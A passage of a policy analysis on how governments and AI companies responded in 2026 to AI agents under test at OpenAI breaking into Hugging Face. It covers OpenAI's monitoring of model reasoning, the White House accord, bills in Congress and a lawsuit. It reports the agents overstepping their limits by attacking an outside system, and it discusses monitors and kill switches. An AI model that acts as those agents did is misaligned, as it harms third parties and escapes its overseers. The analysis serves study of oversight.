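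OpenAI also tightened its testing rules. It now requires automated monitoring of the reasoning its more capable models write out as they work, both in training and in tests where they can use tools. For models in Astra's class, the requirement covers any use of tools. After a severe alert, the staff on call are expected to stop the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI had such monitors before July but wasn't running them on these tests. It later calculated that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

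That claim is easier to make in hindsight, because OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from this incident, and the next incident may look different. Still, the new rules do tighten requirements. They apply before a model reaches customers and cover use inside the company. In *AI 2027*, the fictional company OpenBrain left internal use unregulated.

OpenAI can also change these rules whenever it likes. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, welcomed the pause and argued that companies should give themselves "enough time" to meet reasonable safety standards, whether by choice or because they have to. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) pointed out that nothing guarantees they will. It also noted that several senior safety and ethics staff had recently left OpenAI, including its head of safety systems. In October the company fired three employees.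 According to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026), one of them believed it was because they had put safety ahead of the company's near-term interests. That is one side's account, but voluntary rules depend heavily on the staff who apply them.

The pause kept powerful models off the market only briefly. The public was using GPT-6 Astra by October, and OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in November. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9. The companies decided that a few weeks of extra work was enough, and they did not need any outsider's agreement. The releases are not evidence that anyone lowered a requirement, since a model can be released after passing a stricter test.

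### The White House accord

On September 29 President Trump had lunch with the heads of the largest AI companies and announced that they had agreed on voluntary standards. Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which is part of SpaceX. Microsoft, which had agreed in May to let CAISI test its models, did not sign.

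The accord sets out four layers of control, which Mascellino describes:

1. Each company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training as well as after release. This includes making sure that they don't break into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor assesses the controls.
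4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees the other three and receives their reports.

The first layer addresses what went wrong in July better than a conventional release test would, because it begins during training. But as Mascellino describes them, none of the layers requires an auditor's approval before a model is released. The accord also has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). When a reporter asked why anyone should trust the companies to regulate themselves, he said it was because they were "outstanding people".

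INPO, the nuclear industry's own inspection body, also had no power over licences, but a company that ignored it still had to satisfy the NRC. AI companies have no equivalent federal regulator to satisfy. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

Trump also signed an executive order that day. Unlike the accord, it is legally binding, but it deals with vocabulary. The White House announced in *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) that the order replaces the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* that the accord uses the new term for AI in general, not only for systems smarter than people.

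The accord initially had no deadlines. In October the White House set up a task force, the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. On December 3 it published deadlines agreed with the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By December 31 each company is to have an internal safety monitoring team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By the end of January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to have held a meeting of the board committee.

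The deadlines make the accord more credible because outsiders can check in January whether each company has named an auditor, though they can't yet check much else. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The companies also hire the auditors, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has some reason to be lenient. The published commitments contain no safeguard like the FAA's power to approve the Boeing employees who act on the agency's behalf.

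### Bills in Congress

Members of Congress introduced the FRONTIER Act and the AI Kill Switch Act on July 23, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Long bills take more than two days to write, so the break-ins gave members an occasion to introduce proposals that were already under way. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, sponsored the FRONTIER Act in the House. Restrepo (2026) wrote in *The FRONTIER Act Explained* that it could become the country's first comprehensive framework for overseeing frontier AI.

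Eleven AI bills cleared committee in the summer of 2026, but none had reached the House floor by September 17, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*. One of the 11 would have required developers of advanced AI to report incidents and submit to outside audits. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of AI bills in the two chambers, some meant to regulate the industry and others to help it grow.

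In the Senate, a serious effort to pass a bipartisan AI safety bill gained momentum and then stalled within three weeks. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported on September 10 that senators from both parties might introduce a bill the following week. A draft from the talks would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models and override state laws. On September 15, the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal pressed congressional leaders for a vote on their own AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*). But by the next day, the window for acting before the November elections was "essentially shut" (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). By September 29 the talks had stalled, and Everett and Gold doubted in *Bipartisan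 AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that senators could even introduce a joint bill before the elections.

This burst of activity had other causes besides the break-ins. AI executives were calling for regulation by then, and PBS News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) described their warnings as running into "political intransigence" in Washington. On September 16 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and others, including Consumer Reports and Common Cause, wrote to Senate leaders demanding "mandatory, binding, and enforceable safety standards", citing both whistleblowers and the summer's incidents. They also asked for independent evaluation before companies deploy models "both internally and externally", which would have covered the model that broke into Hugging Face.

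Some House Democrats wanted Speaker Mike Johnson to postpone the recess until Congress had passed AI safeguards, according to CBS News' *As AI rhetoric heats up, Congress stalls on action*. Johnson didn't commit to any legislation. After the White House lunch, he promised that Congress would "keep steady hands at the wheel" and praised the companies' statement of principles.

#### The objection of September 29

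On the morning of the lunch, the Democratic senator Mark Warner asked the Senate to pass an AI bill immediately. According to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026), the bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release, compared with up to 30 days under the voluntary framework. They would also have to report safety incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if national security was in immediate danger.

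Warner had asked for unanimous consent, which lets the Senate pass a bill without a vote unless someone objects. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, objected. Because a single objection was enough to block the bill, the episode doesn't show how many senators opposed it. Warner said every member he had spoken to in either party thought Congress needed to act, and Hawley argued in the *Washington Post* that day for mandatory testing before release. But members would find it much harder to agree on a bill's text.

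Cruz thought the bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and he wanted a role for "independent judges". He also wanted federal standards to deal with the "patchwork" of state laws, and he described AI as a race with China. His point about procedure was fair, because the bill didn't yet have a number and Warner was asking the Senate to create a new regulator without a debate. His worry about unchecked power is also worth considering, given the Commerce Department's order concerning Anthropic in June. However, the administration issued that order without a statute on AI, and a law could have included the judges Cruz asked for.

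The reporting rule in Warner's bill might have exposed the break-ins sooner, depending largely on how the board defined an incident. OpenAI went public two days after its alarm on July 19, within 72 hours. But if the definition had covered what one team saw in late May, a 30-day deadline would have expired before the agents entered Hugging Face.

Brian Schatz, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, said the Senate should return to Washington if AI caused a "catastrophic event" before the election, but could otherwise deal with the issue in the session between the election and January. Even a supporter of mandatory standards apparently didn't think the break-ins justified changing the Senate's calendar.

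#### Stronger bills after the election

In October *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and could even make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. Anthropic had said in June that the government should be able to block unsafe models under a clear and fair procedure. The bill is not necessarily inconsistent with that statement, because a procedure that protects a company from arbitrary orders can also slow justified ones, but Anthropic plainly gains from the protection.

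Around the same time, Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, said he supported a kill switch for AI models that "go rogue". A kill switch would limit the damage from an escaped model that is already running. It would be a release requirement only if the law made companies prove before launch that the switch works.

On November 19, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) presented the plan for what became the SAFE AI Act, which was a discussion draft by early December. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act, and Trahan revised the FRONTIER Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All of them would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models and would let the government block dangerous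 ones. The FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. The MONITOR Act goes furthest, requiring companies to get approval before every release of an advanced model, much as drug companies do.

None of the three proposals would override stronger state laws, whereas the Senate draft in September would have. Hashim and colleagues consider that a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. The proposals got tougher after the companies had signed the accord, which suggests that it did not satisfy everyone in Congress. It is less clear that the proposals became more likely to pass, because Republicans such as Cruz had said they wanted state laws overridden in return for accepting federal standards. Bills that leave this out may lack their best means of winning Republican support.

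### A lawsuit and a call for an international agreement

California sued OpenAI on November 16. According to the *Los Angeles Times*, the state alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not use its monitors during these tests and that they would have caught the agents in time, which may help the state's case.

A large judgment against OpenAI would lead every developer to expect to pay for more of the harm it causes, though a lawsuit doesn't create a test that models must pass. Congress did the opposite in 1976, when it shielded the makers of the swine flu vaccine from liability. The OpenAI case could last for years, and the sum at stake may be small compared with the cost of delaying a frontier model, because the damage to Hugging Face was limited.

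On November 30, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" that would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. In the announcement, his office also warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction, so the break-ins were at most part of the reason for his call.

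Governments negotiated two binding treaties within five months of Chernobyl, whereas Britain was still proposing to start talks four months after OpenAI's disclosure. The comparison is slightly unfair because governments already had the IAEA to negotiate through after Chernobyl. *Business Quarter* reported that Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill, although a parliamentary committee had called for a bill in September. If the talks are slow, the compact could delay binding rules in Britain.

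### What was binding by early December

| Date in 2026 | Step | Status |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | FRONTIER Act and AI Kill Switch Act | Proposed |
| August | OpenAI's training pause and monitoring rules | Adopted by the company, which can reverse them |
| September 29 | Warner's bill, with 45 days of access before release | Proposed, then blocked by one objection |
| September 29 | White House accord with four layers of control | Promised |
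| September 29 | Executive order replacing the term "artificial intelligence" | Legally binding, but no effect on testing |
| November 16 | California's suit against OpenAI | Filed, with no effect on testing unless the state wins or settles |
| November 30 | Manchester Compact | Proposed |
| December 3 | Outside auditors by December 31 and minimum internal standards by January 31 | Promised |
| Early December | SAFE AI Act draft, MONITOR Act and revised FRONTIER Act | Proposed |

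The federal government imposed no binding release requirement in the four and a half months from the break-ins to early December. The binding American rules that applied to frontier models, such as California's duty to report serious incidents, predated the break-ins.

There is also no good evidence that the break-ins led anyone to loosen a requirement, the outcome that scenarios of haste would predict. Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but it did so in February, five months before the break-ins. Its draft bill might weaken the government's position, but it has not passed. Cruz cited the race with China in arguing against a new rule, but did not try to remove an existing one. The federal government had few requirements to remove, so this is a weak test of the prediction. OpenAI is a better test because it had its own requirements and close competitors. It made those requirements stricter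 and delayed its largest training run.

Four and a half months is too short to conclude that Congress won't act. Of the laws that followed earlier accidents, only one had passed by this point:

| Crisis | Time until the law |
|---|---|
| Thalidomide, 1962 | Less than 3 months after the first big American newspaper story |
| Sulfanilamide elixir, 1937 | About 8 months after the first reports of deaths |
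| Boeing 737 MAX, 2019 | 21 months after the second crash |
| Vioxx, 2004 | 3 years after the withdrawal |
| AI agent break-ins, 2026 | None after 4½ months |

In the two fastest cases, Congress had already been working on a bill for years, and many people had died or been born with severe injuries. Neither was true of the break-ins, so the 737 MAX and Vioxx cases are probably better guides to how long a law might take, if one passes at all.

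Agencies acted far faster than Congress after several of those accidents. Officials suspended polio vaccinations within two weeks of the first reported case, and the FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash. The lack of a comparable order after the July break-ins is therefore stronger evidence than the lack of a law. The Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic within hours in June, but in August OpenAI "voluntarily informed" the administration that it would delay Astra, according to a White House official quoted by Axios.

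### Why the response stayed mostly voluntary

People saw AI as the cause of the harm, which should have favoured restraint. OpenAI called the break-ins a "warning shot". It also warned that other models, including ones anyone can download, would soon be as capable, and that defenders would have to prepare for faster and better coordinated attacks. This warning could become an argument for getting the best models to defenders quickly. In the months after July, though, few people centred the debate on AI's usefulness as a remedy.

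Waiting did little visible harm to the public. OpenAI said its precautions had caused significant expense and delays to its research, but no customers or patients lost a product or treatment. The harm from not waiting was also hard to see. The break-in was at a company most people have never heard of, limited private data was taken, and voters had no victims to identify with. The Three Mile Island accident also did little measurable harm, but it frightened many people into leaving their homes.

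Concern about rivals mattered more in Congress than at OpenAI. Cruz invoked China, as Trump had in May when he shelved his executive order. OpenAI paused for two weeks without waiting for its competitors to do the same, but it would be harder for one company to hold back for six months.

Nobody in government had a power that suited the problem. Officials could use export controls to stop Anthropic's models in June because foreigners were using them. The model behind the break-ins had no customers and OpenAI had already shut off access to it, so an order against it would have achieved nothing. CAISI also had no authority over how OpenAI ran its tests. The accord filled that gap quickly and without a fight. Politicians could also cite it when asked what they had done, so fear of blame put less pressure on them to pass a law.

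No single proposal had enough support. Thalidomide had revived one bill, but the break-ins produced competing bills that differed on who should regulate AI, what powers the regulator should have and how to treat state law. The companies also promoted their own drafts. Time is also short, since the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that hasn't passed by then.
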